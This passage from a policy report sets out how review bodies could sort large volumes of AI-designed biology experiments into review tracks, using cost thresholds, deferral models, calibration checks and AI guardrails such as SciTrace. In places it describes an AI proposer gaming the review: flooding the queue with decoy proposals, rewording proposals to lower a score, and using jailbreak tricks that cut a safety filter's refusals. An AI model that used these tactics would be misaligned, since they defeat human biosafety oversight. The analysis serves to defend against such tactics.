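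ASM objects that shutting down such broad categories of research would impede the response to future outbreaks, according to a statement quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, would rather invest in safe facilities and training. Infection Control Today (2026) reports similar warnings from several experts that the policy could unintentionally harm public health. Neither side has published an estimate of how many dangerous or useful experiments the policy would stop.

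### Reading the proposal and forecasting the result

Each policy uses more than one method, so comparing the questions reviewers must answer under each is more useful than calling one a lookup and the other a forecast.

| Question | Policy | How a sorter could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Which risk group is the agent in? | NIH draft | Look it up, and flag it if it is missing |
| Has anyone modified the agent? | NIH draft | Read the methods and the history of the strain |
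| Is the added gene low-risk? | NIH draft | Look up known genes, and predict the effect of new ones |
| Are the sequences more dangerous together? | NIH draft | Forecast |
| Does the work involve a country or institution of concern? | July policy | Check names against a list |
| Would the work recreate an extinct agent? | July policy | Mostly read the aim and the sequence |
| Could the agent spread more easily afterwards? | July policy | Forecast |
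| Could the consequences for society be significant? | July policy | Forecast |

Reviewers can sort a large volume of proposals if they can answer the sorting questions from the text, as long as each proposal names its materials correctly. An auditor can repeat the check, much as Hall and colleagues did for VA protocols. The weakness of this approach, as Lingenfelter puts it, is that a familiar organism can acquire an unfamiliar property.

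Forecasting an experiment's consequences can catch dangers that sorting by agent misses, but errors in the forecasts are much harder to count. If a board stops an experiment because it might make a virus more transmissible, nobody learns whether the board was right. Experts could review the same proposals separately to see how often they agree, though agreement would not show that they were correct.

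A review body could ask the two kinds of question in turn. Software would first check proposals for living pathogens, toxins, new organisms and unlisted materials, and only those that contained one would need a forecast. If 2% of the 100,000 did, people would make 2,000 forecasts a year, which would take 1,000 hours at half an hour each. The July policy has no such first step, because it requires all life sciences research at institutions with federal life sciences funding to be evaluated against its definitions. An institution could still use this software check internally to decide where its experts should look first.

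A machine that designs experiments often already has a forecast of their results. If a system assigns probabilities to its hypotheses, as the robot Adam did, a review body could require it to state how likely each of the seven outcomes is. A high probability would be a good reason to flag the proposal, but a low one should count for little unless someone has compared the system's past predictions with its results, because the estimate, like an investigator's signed attestation, comes from the party seeking approval.

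The July policy also requires investigators to attest to their forecast before applying for funding, when an AI system may not yet have designed most of the experiments. They must also keep evaluating the work, halt at once if it may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, and report this within 24 hours. In an unattended laboratory, the software would have to recognise such a result and stop the robots before they started the next round.

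## Setting the threshold for full committee review

The sorter sends a proposal to full committee review when the forecast probability that the experiment is hazardous is above a threshold. The threshold depends on how much harm the experiment could do, how often the committee would prevent that harm, and how much time and money a review takes. A forecast of 1% is therefore not enough by itself to decide whether the committee should see a proposal.

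### The basic rule

Let p be the probability that a proposal is hazardous, whether the estimate comes from a person, a set of rules or a model. Let H be the average harm that a hazardous proposal does if it runs as written. Clearing the proposal then carries an expected loss of pH. Full review costs c, which includes the reviewers' time and the delay to the experiment, and stops the harm with probability r. The expected loss with review is c + (1 − r)pH, so review is the cheaper choice when

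prH > c.

Dividing by rH gives the threshold, p* = c/(rH).

Suppose a review costs $2,000, the committee stops 80% of the harm, and a hazardous proposal does $10 million of damage on average. The threshold is 2,000/(0.8 × 10,000,000), or 1 in 4,000. Reviewing 4,000 proposals with exactly that probability would cost $8 million. On average one of them would be hazardous, and reviewing it would save $8 million, so the committee would break even.

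Doctors use a rule of the same form to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) calculate the threshold by dividing the harm a treatment causes by the harm from the disease that it prevents. They also weight the treatment's harm by how much the patient minds it compared with the disease. A review body makes a similar value judgement when it assigns dollar values to both a delayed experiment and an injured technician.

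H is an average, and using the worst case instead is an easy mistake. If one in 100 hazardous experiments causes an accident costing $1 billion, H is $10 million. Entering $1 billion would make the threshold a hundred times too low. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of a related error in medicine, where doctors sometimes define a disease by the outcome that treatment should prevent, and so count that outcome in both the probability and the harm.

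The value of r should include only the share of harm that full review would stop beyond what the lighter track stops. If an expedited reviewer would stop 60% of the harm and the committee would stop 80%, r is 0.2 and the threshold rises to 1 in 1,000. Even 80% may be too high for a real committee, because reviews by the 20 IRBs often failed to address how risks compared with benefits.

### When the possible harm is very large

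With the same c and r, the threshold falls in proportion as the harm rises.

| Average harm if hazardous | Threshold for full review |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1 in 40 |
| $1 million | 1 in 400 |
| $10 million | 1 in 4,000 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 400,000 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 400 million |

Using the same probability threshold for every proposal would send the committee too many proposals that risk only a minor spill, or too few that could cause an epidemic. The sorter therefore has to estimate the size of the harm as well as its probability.

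If nobody can put an upper bound on H, the threshold falls to zero and every proposal with any chance of catastrophe goes to full review. People can imagine a remote route to catastrophe for many biology experiments, so the threshold would no longer separate the proposals that need full review from those that don't. Reviewers could not rank the proposals by expected loss either, because the expected loss is unlimited whether the chance of unlimited harm is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

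Mirror organisms, which could in theory threaten all life on Earth, are one such case. The practical answer is to exclude such work from the formula and name categories that always go to full review or are prohibited. Within a category, the committee can rank proposals by probability alone. A review body could instead cap H at, say, $1 trillion, but the cap would then determine the threshold, so the committee should choose the cap openly rather than leave it to whoever configures the software.

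### The reject option and learning to defer

The rule's formal basis comes from pattern recognition. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a machine should decline to classify a case. To "reject" a case here means to leave it to someone else, not to refuse an experiment. The best policy is to reject a case whenever the expected loss from the machine's best guess exceeds the loss from rejecting it.

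*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a two-class example in which a mistake has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of 0.2. The classifier predicts yes if the probability of yes is above 80%, predicts no if it is below 20%, and rejects everything in between. In experiment review, the lower boundary is p*, which is much lower than 20% because the loss from wrongly clearing a hazard is thousands of times the loss from a review.

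Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every rejected case, as if the expert who receives them were equally good at all of them. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced that fixed penalty with the expert's expected error, an approach they call learning to defer. In their example, a model is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, but the doctor is even worse, so the model should make the diagnosis despite its uncertainty.

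The threshold also depends on r, the fraction of incidents that the committee's review would prevent. If a biosafety committee would stop 80% of spills but only 10% of misuse, its threshold for misuse is eight times higher at the same level of harm, because its review would prevent so little misuse. That is a reason to send possible misuse to people who can recognise it, not a reason to clear it without their review. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows how to train a model to decide when to defer to an expert, using samples of the expert's decisions. A committee's archive could supply those samples, but some of the decisions may have been wrong.

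A review body that cannot agree on a penalty for each review can still use the method. In *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) compared three ways of defining the problem: a fixed penalty per rejection, a maximum risk among the accepted cases, and a minimum share of cases to accept. They proved that all three lead to the same strategy, which is to rank cases by expected loss and reject those above a cutoff. A committee with 500 places could take the 500 proposals with the highest prH.

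Cases that tie at the threshold may need a random draw. Machine-generated proposals would produce many such ties, since hundreds of near-copies could get the same score. The committee would do better to review one of the near-copies and apply its decision to the rest, provided that they share the feature in doubt.

### The flags from 100,000 proposals

Suppose 100 of the 100,000 proposals in the earlier example are hazardous, and the sorter has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%.

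| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 flagged proposals (4.5%) are hazardous, so committee members would read about 21 harmless proposals for every hazardous one. The sorter is right about 98% of the time, but harmless proposals outnumber hazardous ones by 999 to 1, so a 2% error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones.

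The committee should want to see every flagged case, even though few are real hazards. At $10 million per hazardous proposal, a 4.5% chance of a hazard is about 180 times the threshold.

The sorter clears five of the hundred hazardous proposals, so a cleared proposal has an average probability of about 1 in 19,600 of being hazardous. That is safely below the threshold of 1 in 4,000 for an average harm of $10 million. But the five are unlikely to be a random sample of the hundred, and their average harm could be much higher. At about $49 million, the threshold falls to 1 in 19,600, and above that amount even cleared proposals would need full review. For proposals that could do $1 billion of harm, fewer than 1 in 400,000 of those cleared could be hazardous.

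The committee can review 500 cases. If the sorter still catches 95% of the hazardous proposals, 95 of those cases would be real hazards, leaving room for 405 false flags. The sorter could therefore flag no more than 0.4% of the 99,900 harmless proposals. Its specificity would have to rise from 98% to 99.6%, which means removing four-fifths of its false flags without missing any more hazards.

### When flags exceed capacity

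On these figures, the review body should first try to expand. Reviewing the 1,593 cases beyond its capacity would cost $3.2 million. If it picked 500 flagged cases at random and cleared the rest, about 72 hazards would go ahead without full review, and the committee could have prevented roughly $580 million of the resulting harm. At 14 hours a case, reviewing all 2,093 cases would take about 14 full-time people. A review body may be unable to find that many qualified reviewers, or to pay them, since the laboratories and the public who benefit from safer experiments do not necessarily fund it.

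The quickest alternative is to raise the score threshold until only 500 proposals exceed it. If the sorter's scores for harmless and hazardous proposals follow two bell curves of equal width, its sensitivity would drop from 95% to about 86%, and it would miss 14 or 15 hazards instead of five. That is much better than choosing at random, because the ranking keeps the most suspicious cases. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains this pattern with Chow's curve of errors against rejections, on which the first rejections prevent the most errors. The 1,593 dropped cases would contain nine or ten hazards, or about 1 in 170, which is still 24 times the break-even threshold for review. The review body would therefore save $3.2 million but accept about $76 million in avoidable harm.

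The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made a similar choice for its database of software vulnerabilities. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026), and analysts struggled for more than two years to add severity scores and other details to each entry. In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every vulnerability and moved to a risk-based model. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, as saying that the ability to keep up was "just not there". The load kept growing, and by mid-November more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had appeared in 2026, according to Abdullahi's *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026). Unlike NIST, which can return to a neglected entry later, a committee can't review an experiment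 that has already run.

#### A middle track

An expedited reviewer could screen the flagged cases before the committee sees them. Suppose the reviewer spends half an hour on each of the 2,093 cases, forwards 95% of the hazardous ones and correctly clears 80% of the harmless ones. The committee would then receive about 90 hazards and 400 false flags, and these 490 cases would just fit within its capacity. About ten hazards would escape in total, fewer than if the review body raised the threshold, but the screening would take about 1,050 hours. The 80% estimate may be optimistic, because these harmless proposals looked dangerous enough for the software to flag them.

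The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a middle track for new chemicals. Manufacturers can apply for exemptions from the full 90-day review, such as for chemicals they will make in small volumes. EPA says these applications make up over half of the new-chemical submissions it receives each year, and it reviews them in 30 to 60 days. It may grant an exemption only after the manufacturer accepts limits on how it will process, use or dispose of the chemical. Similar conditions would suit experiments, since a reviewer could reduce a volume or remove a reagent to avoid a full review.

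#### Letting the queue grow

A committee can also accept every flag and let proposals wait. The simplest model in queueing theory has cases arriving at random and a single server handling them one at a time, with random service times. If λ cases arrive each year and the server can handle μ, the average time from arrival to decision is 1/(μ − λ) years. For a committee that can handle 500:

| Flags per year | Average time to a decision |
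|---|---|
| 400 | 4 days |
| 450 | 7 days |
| 490 | 5 weeks |
| 499 | 1 year |
| 500 or more | Grows without limit |

A real committee would also make applicants wait for its next meeting. Waits become long well before a committee reaches full capacity, so even the 490 cases from the middle track would delay an automated laboratory too much. If the committee had to review all 2,093 flags, its backlog would grow by 1,593 a year, and a proposal filed at the end of the first year would wait more than three years.

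Annual totals also don't show bursts in workload. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves et al., 2024) limits the number of cases each expert can take in each batch, because work spread evenly over a month can still be uneven from day to day. The rounds of the GPT-5 project ranged from 32 to 146 plates, so a committee with ten places a week could have spare places one week and far too few the next.

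Adding a case to a long queue delays the cases behind it, so review causes more delay as the backlog grows. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes a formula for the total waiting penalty when experts clear a backlog of b cases and finish at most one per period. If each case adds a penalty of w for every period it waits, and the experts finish a case with probability m in each period, the expected total is w·b(b + 1)/(2m). The total for a backlog of 100 is therefore about 92 times the total for a backlog of 10.

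Suppose the committee reliably decides two cases each working day and each waiting case costs its laboratory $50 a day. A period is then half a day, w is $25 and m is 1. With 200 cases waiting, one more adds about $5,000 in waiting costs. If review costs $2,000 with no queue, c rises to about $7,000 and the threshold rises from 1 in 4,000 to about 1 in 1,140.

Saketos and colleagues prove that, in their model, the best policy compares the expected loss from an error with this changing cost of review. Lykouris and Weng (2024) reach a similar rule for social media in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023. They argue that fixed thresholds are inefficient when the numbers of posts and reviewers keep changing. Their algorithm sends a post to a human reviewer only if the loss avoided outweighs the delay to other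 posts.

Laboratories should be careful about copying a threshold that rises with the queue. In the model of Saketos and colleagues, the system has to accept the AI's answer when the experts' queue is full. In a laboratory, that would mean running a suspicious experiment because the committee was busy. Proposers could also exploit the rising threshold. A system could submit hundreds of harmless proposals that look dangerous, wait for the threshold to rise, and then submit a hazardous one. Counting each proposer's backlog separately would remove most of the benefit of this tactic.

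#### Refusing by default

If the default is refusal, an experiment that the committee has not reviewed by the deadline does not run. The proposer can change it or resubmit it later. This prevents a backlog from causing false clearances, but it mostly blocks harmless work, which makes up more than 95% of the flagged cases.

US law on new chemicals imposes part of this cost, because a manufacturer may not make a new chemical until the EPA has ruled on its risks. According to GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, the EPA typically made its decision within the 90-day review period less than 10% of the time between 2017 and 2022. Some manufacturers told GAO that delays had hurt their relationships with customers. The delays could also favour existing chemicals over newer ones that might be safer. An estimate of c that covers only reviewers' salaries would leave out both effects.

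Refusal can still be the right answer for an experiment of modest value. In Pauker and Kassirer's medical model, from *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), a doctor withholds treatment if the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, treats without testing if it is above an upper one, and tests only in between. Similarly, a proposed experiment can be cleared, reviewed or refused. Because the committee misses one hazard in five, an average flagged proposal would still carry about $91,000 of expected harm after review. After including the cost of the review and the chance that the committee stops the work, review is justified only if the experiment is worth at least about $96,000. Few single plates of protein mixtures are worth that much, so asking the laboratory to drop the suspicious ingredient is probably better than using one of the 500 review places.

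### When the numbers are guesses

Even bad estimates of p and H can be enough to sort many proposals, because the sorter only has to determine which side of the threshold a proposal is on. Committees will object that nobody knows p or H for a new experiment, and that dividing one guess by another adds only false precision. That objection is sound for proposals near the threshold. The invented examples below use the same $2,000 cost and 80% chance of prevention.

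| Proposal | p | H | Expected saving from review (prH) | Decision | Could a tenfold error change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New concentration of an approved salt | 1 in 1 million | $100,000 | $0.08 | Clear | No |
| Unattended heating of a common solvent | 1 in 5,000 | $1 million | $160 | Clear | No |
| Familiar bacterium in a larger volume | 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | $800 | Clear | Yes |
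| Reagent of unknown toxicity | 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | $8,000 | Full review | Yes |
| Growing bacteria that survived a drug | 1 in 100 | $10 million | $80,000 | Full review | No |
| Altering a respiratory virus | 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | $800,000 | Full review | No |

A tenfold error in either direction can change the decision only when the expected saving is between $200 and $20,000. Proposals in that band are good candidates for a middle track, where a specialist may be able to settle the doubt in half an hour. If both p and H are wrong by a factor of ten in the same direction, the band widens to $20–$200,000, and only the decisions on the salt and the virus are secure.

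When the estimates are poor, a review body can also start from a cautious one. Saketos and colleagues propose an algorithm that assumes the lowest accuracy for the AI consistent with the evidence, so it refers more cases to experts until they have checked enough answers. In experiment review, the committee would have a heavy load in the first months, when it is least able to handle one.

Fixed rules sometimes do better than estimates, for example when the errors in the estimates follow a pattern. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and that a separate threshold for each class gave better results on satellite and aerial images. A sorter that consistently underestimates the danger of toxins needs a stricter threshold for them or, in the extreme case, a rule that sends every proposal involving toxins to the committee.

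Unfamiliar work also needs a rule that does not depend on a classifier's estimate of hazard. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases, which resemble both classes, from novel ones, which resemble nothing in the training data. Many common classifiers can detect only ambiguity, so they may confidently give a new kind of experiment a very low probability of hazard. One rule that avoids this problem is to send every unlisted material to full review, similar to the FDA's default for new device types.

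Rules are also harder to manipulate than scores. If rewording a proposal lowers its score from 1 in 3,900 to 1 in 3,950, a system that sees the score can use that feedback to get closer to clearance. A rule about which organism is in the tube provides no such feedback, and rewording won't change the result if the laboratory checks the tube. However, rules produce more false flags, as the pause on tuberculosis projects probably showed.

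For common hazards with limited harm, such as hot solvents, the formula usually works better because a laboratory can record thousands of runs and correct its estimates. A committee can also use both methods. If it had room for 500 full reviews a year and fixed rules filled 200 of them, it could give the remaining 300 to the other proposals with the highest expected savings.

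## Choosing who or what does the sorting

Someone or something must estimate each proposal's probability of hazard for the threshold formula or apply the fixed rules. This sorter could be a staff member with a decision chart, a program that follows fixed rules, a language model, or a model built only to estimate the chance of harm.

| Sorter | What it reads | What it produces | How it fails | Cost per proposal |
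|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff with a decision chart | The application, and the investigator's answers to questions | A track and a reason | Misreads a definition, or tires | Perhaps ten minutes of paid time |
| Fixed software rules | Form fields, reagent lists, instrument code | A track, the same every time | Misses hazards that no rule describes, or relies on a wrong entry | Almost nothing once someone has written the rules |
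| Language model | Free text and code | A label or score, with an explanation | Overlooks or invents details, and may change its answer on a second run | Under a minute of computing, probably cents |
| Non-agentic probability model | Data, and a description of the experiment | A probability of harm | Lacks the right theory, or calculates badly | Unknown, probably the most computing |

A review body should choose a sorter mainly by its errors rather than its cost. At ten minutes each, sorting 100,000 proposals a year by hand would take about 16,700 hours, or eight full-time people. A language model would cost $10,000, assuming 10 cents a proposal. Large institutions already spend more than that on review. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* (Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of running the IRB at one leading US academic centre at around $4.5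 million in 2024. On the figures used earlier, where the committee prevents 80% of an average harm of $10 million, catching one more hazardous proposal is worth about $8 million.

### Charts and fixed rules

At Brigham Young University, an IRB administrator assigns each submission to one of the three tracks, and exempt studies take three to five days, according to BYU's *types of review*. A worksheet makes the sorting more uniform but leaves some of the judgement to its user. UMass Boston's *HRP 312 WORKSHEET Exemption Determination* begins with factual items, such as whether the FDA regulates the research or whether it involves interactions with prisoners, and ticking any one of them rules out exemption. The user must then confirm that the study carries no more than minimal risk and selects its subjects equitably.

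A program could answer the first items from a form, but it could answer the later ones only if someone had already defined "minimal risk" as a list of procedures. People can answer both, but not reliably. Reviewers at the VA wrongly exempted ten of 60 protocols.

Fixed rules suit machine-written proposals because the instrument code already lists every reagent and volume. However, the rules can miss hazards that their writers didn't anticipate. Sending any proposal that uses a material the rules don't list to full review catches some of these hazards, but not those that arise when familiar materials are combined.

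### What the tests of language models measured

Language models can read untidy descriptions that fixed rules can't handle. To choose a review track, a model must find the relevant facts, recognise the hazard and then apply the rules. The available tests mostly cover the first two steps.

Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, tested only fact extraction. They ran OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o on Japanese clinical research documents, ten times for each item. GPT-4o got the research design and the risks and benefits right every time. It got the objectives and background fully right eight times, compared with three for GPT-4. One assessor graded the answers without a verified reference set, and a score of ten out of ten is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 72%.

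In one of the mistakes, the output shortened "trastuzumab BS", a near-copy of a cancer drug, to "trastuzumab", the name of the original. If a model dropped the suffix from a bacterial strain's name in the same way, a drug-resistant organism could reach the sorter labelled as an ordinary one. Detailed instructions made the output more consistent. With them, GPT-4o listed the same two benefits to participants in all ten runs, while with a standard prompt it listed anywhere from three to eight.

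Hosseini and colleagues describe a test that comes closer to measuring judgement, in which Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan gave three chatbots ten IRB cases. The chatbots identified conflicts of interest and vulnerable groups, but their risk assessments, which matter most for sorting, were incomplete or inconsistent. Nobody graded the quality of the answers. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan as evidence that AI can help assess eligibility for expedited review. Assessing eligibility does involve choosing a review track, but the paper doesn't give the study's error rate.

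A few tools already produce output that resembles a sorting decision. *EthicAlly* (Grohmann, 2025) presents a prototype in which Claude Sonnet 4 reads a social-science proposal and, within 30 to 60 seconds, returns a report that includes a risk score from 1 to 5. Researchers are meant to use it before they apply, and Grohmann does not argue for automating the committee's decision. A committee that wanted to put every proposal scoring 1 on the exempt track would first need to know how many hazardous studies receive that score.

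Grohmann also warns that a model may interpret the same proposal differently from one run to the next, and that the reasoning it displays may not match how it reached the answer. Taking the majority answer from five runs would reduce this variation but would not correct a mistake the model makes every time. A model trained on one committee's past decisions could also learn that committee's biases, for example against qualitative research. If proposers have access to the scoring tool, a machine can test drafts on it before submitting one, as it could with an instant web form for exemptions.

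*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could identify physical hazards in realistic laboratory scenarios, and none exceeded 70% accuracy. If a sorter caught no more than 70% of hazardous proposals, at least 30 of the 100 in the earlier example would escape full review.

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models and found science safety among their weak areas. It measured whether a model gives out dangerous knowledge, which is a different skill from judging someone else's plan. One result is still relevant to sorting, because several models gave out restricted knowledge when requests were disguised as academic inquiry or process optimisation, and almost every experiment proposal is written in that language.

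Some of these models are well over a year old, and current ones would probably do better. But none of these results includes a sensitivity and a specificity for sorting a realistic mixture of harmless and hazardous proposals into tracks, and a newer model would not fill that gap.

Hosseini and colleagues argue that people must always make the final decision, because ethical oversight involves value judgements. For biosafety, they add that a precaution suitable at one institution may be wrong at another. A review body can answer much of this objection by having people write the rules and approve the ranges, and using software only to apply them. But anyone who adopts a system in which software clears most of 100,000 proposals unread has to accept that the software is making some of the final decisions.

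### Carrying a risk record from idea to experiment

A sorter that reads only the finished proposal doesn't see the work that led to it. *SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a running record of risk while an AI agent does research. The system builds on an earlier one, SafeScientist, whose filters check each stage separately, so a warning about an idea never reaches the filter that checks the experiment.

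SciTrace works in four stages: forming the idea, running the experiment, writing it up and reviewing it. At each stage the model receives the current task, the warnings so far and similar past checks, and returns one of five levels from "safe" to "block". The overall level is the highest returned so far, and it rises one more step when certain hazards occur together, such as dual-use biology and hazardous synthesis.

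Another check runs before every use of a tool, such as a database search or a simulation. It adds 0.4 if the underlying request is harmful, 0.4 if the whole sequence of steps is dangerous, and up to 0.2 if the step is unsafe in itself. The software allows a step that scores below 0.4, changes one that scores from 0.4 to 0.5, and blocks anything higher. So a step that is unsafe only in itself scores at most 0.2 and goes ahead. Those weights make sense for catching misuse, but a laboratory worried about accidents would have to change them.

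In one test, an agent looked up resistance genes in a dangerous bacterium, compared them with a database and then asked for a prediction of a protein's structure. SafeScientist approved each step. SciTrace scored the third step at 0.4 because of the sequence of steps, and steered the agent to a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*.

Swaminathan and colleagues ran 240 high-risk research tasks and 120 tasks involving tools, across six sciences. With the model Qwen2.5-72B, SciTrace raised the share of safe tool calls from 78.1% to 92.5%, and the share of tasks rejected from 87% to 93%. SafeScientist had approved every step of 80 sequences that were dangerous as a whole, and SciTrace caught 63 (79%, 95% confidence interval 69% to 86%). It did worst in information science, where it missed five of 14 sequences, including one that combined a staff directory, publication records and salary bands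 into sensitive profiles of employees.

These results cover recognising and stopping hazards, not sorting proposals into tracks. The 240 research tasks were all high-risk, so a system that refused everything would have had a perfect rejection rate. Direct refusals rose by only 5.9 percentage points, with larger gains in safe alternatives and safe completions, which suggests that SciTrace wasn't just refusing more. But the results don't show how many of a review body's 99,900 harmless proposals a system like SciTrace would flag.

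Tricks such as role-play, encoded text or splitting the task into pieces also lowered SciTrace's rejection rate with GPT-4o, from 95% for plain requests to 73–81%. A proposer that revises after each refusal may find some of these tricks by chance.

The extra checks took little time, lengthening a run by 37–44%, or about 21 seconds for GPT-4o. A review body could require proposers to attach a record like this one, so that a committee member could read warnings going back to when the idea was formed. SciTrace's record covers only a single run, so a review body's version would have to follow the strain from one proposal to the next to connect the three requests in the earlier drug-resistance example. It would also need better retrieval. SciTrace finds past checks by matching keywords, so a warning about a "nerve agent precursor" may not turn up when the next task mentions "organophosphate synthesis".

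### When a score is a probability

EthicAlly's 1-to-5 score and SciTrace's 0-to-1 score are not probabilities, so they can't be used directly in the threshold formula. A forecast can be used as a probability only if it is calibrated, which means, for example, that about 10% of the proposals given a 10% chance of being hazardous are hazardous.

Suppose a committee fully reviews 1,240 proposals and compares what it finds with a model's forecasts.

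| Forecast | Proposals | Hazards expected | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 9 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 22 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 8 |

The two lower forecasts are about right. The 50% forecasts are too high, since only 20% of those proposals were hazardous. The committee could correct for this by reading "50%" as 20%.

A well-calibrated model can still sort proposals badly. If 100 of 100,000 proposals are hazardous, a model that gives every proposal a 0.1% probability of being hazardous is perfectly calibrated but cannot separate the hazardous ones from the rest.

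Rare harms make calibration very hard to check. The break-even threshold in the earlier example was 1 in 4,000. If a committee reviews n proposals and finds no hazards, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show that a group of cleared proposals is below 1 in 4,000, it would have to review about 12,000 of them and find no hazards, which would take 24 years at 500 reviews a year. For experiments that could do $1 billion of harm, where the threshold is 1 in 400,000, it would need 1.2 million reviews.

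A shorter check can be falsely reassuring. If the model's forecast is 1 in 4,000 and the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a year of 500 reviews would still have a 61% chance of finding no hazards. The committee also misses some hazards, which makes any model look safer than it is.

A review body can test a model's forecasts of common events, such as whether a mixture warms by more than five degrees or a culture becomes contaminated. An automated laboratory produces thousands of such results a month. A model that forecasts them badly should not be used to sort proposals. Good forecasts are useful evidence, but the model may still misjudge rare accidents, because ordinary runs may never have triggered the mechanisms that cause them.

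### A sorter with no goals

Bengio, Cohen, Fornasiere and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system called Scientist AI whose main output would be probabilities of this kind. It is non-agentic, meaning it has no goals of its own and takes no actions in the world. One part generates theories that could explain the available data and gives each a probability, and another uses those theories to answer questions, also with probabilities. One proposed use is as a guardrail that estimates the chance that an AI agent's next action will cause harm and blocks the action if that chance is too high. In experiment review, a high estimate would send the proposal to the committee.

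A system without goals would appeal to a review body because it would be independent, with no reason to help a proposer. Hosseini and colleagues worry that a reviewing AI might be biased towards other automated systems and assess them too favourably. A system without goals could still be wrong about chemistry, and the 2025 paper is a research plan that gives no error rates for reviewing experiments.

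Bengio, Cohen, Malkin and colleagues worked out some of the mathematics in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). The true chance of harm is unknown because nobody knows which theory of an experiment is true, so the paper derives upper limits on that chance. The invented example below has three theories about heating a new reagent. Each theory's weight is its probability given the data so far.

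| Theory | Weight | Chance of harm if true | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reagent is stable | 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0009% |
| It breaks down slowly | 9% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.009% |
| It breaks down violently | 1% | 20% | 0.2% |

The ordinary Bayesian estimate is the sum of the last column, 0.21%, or about 1 in 480. The bound is more cautious and takes three steps:

1. Multiply each theory's weight by its chance of harm.
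2. Pick the theory with the largest product, here the violent breakdown.
3. Use that theory's own chance of harm, 20%, as the upper limit.

The limit holds if the true theory has at least as much weight as the one picked. Step 2 picked the theory with the largest product, so the true theory's product can't be larger. If its weight is also at least as great, its chance of harm can't be greater than the picked theory's.

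When observations are independent and come from one unchanging process, the weight on the true theory approaches 100% as data accumulate, so the condition is eventually met. The theorem does not give the amount of data needed.

Data from an automated laboratory are not independent, because the system chooses each round based on the last. For this case the paper relies on a different fact. The chance that the weight on the true theory ever drops below a fraction δ of its starting value is at most δ. If the true theory started at 10% and δ is 5%, then with at least 95% probability its weight never falls below 0.5%. In a simplified version of the method, the sorter can drop every theory with less weight than that and take the highest chance of harm among the rest. All three theories remain here, so the limit is again 20%.

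Both versions assume that the list included the true theory, or one that makes the same predictions, with a starting weight above zero. They also assume that the system can compute the weights exactly and that someone has defined harm precisely enough for each theory to assign it a probability. For a new kind of hazard, the first assumption is the most likely to fail. The dependent-data version also requires a guess at the true theory's starting weight. If that weight is one in a million, the cut-off falls to one in 20 million, and for nearly any experiment some far-fetched theory above the cut-off will predict a disaster.

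Bengio and colleagues list several of these difficulties as open problems. The limits may be far too cautious, and there is no efficient way yet to compute the weights or search for the cautious theory. Harm is hard to specify fully. An approximate estimator may also be wrong in exactly the cases where safety depends on it.

An overcautious sorter would use up many of the committee's review slots. Suppose more tests cut the weight of the violent theory to 1 in 100,000 and raise the weight of the stable theory by the same amount. The ordinary estimate falls to about 1 in 9,900, below the threshold of 1 in 4,000, so a sorter using it would clear the experiment. The three-step bound is now based on slow breakdown and equals 1 in 1,000, so a sorter using the bound would send the experiment to full review. For a familiar salt, where every plausible theory predicts almost no harm, the two methods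 would agree. The bound is therefore most practical for confirming that work is routine and least practical for new materials, which the committee would want to review anyway.

### Shared blind spots

Using two sorters and flagging whatever either one flags can catch more hazards, but the gain depends on how much their misses overlap. If each misses 5% of hazards and their errors are independent, both miss 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05). If they miss exactly the same hazards, the figure stays at 5%. The table gives the cases in between, where a correlation of 0 means independent misses and 1 means identical ones.

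| Correlation between misses | Hazards that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 5% |

Even a correlation of 0.3 makes joint misses nearly seven times as common as they would be if misses were independent. Models from different companies learn from many of the same papers and websites, so some correlation is likely. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* lists "cognitive monoculture" as a current limitation of AI scientists.

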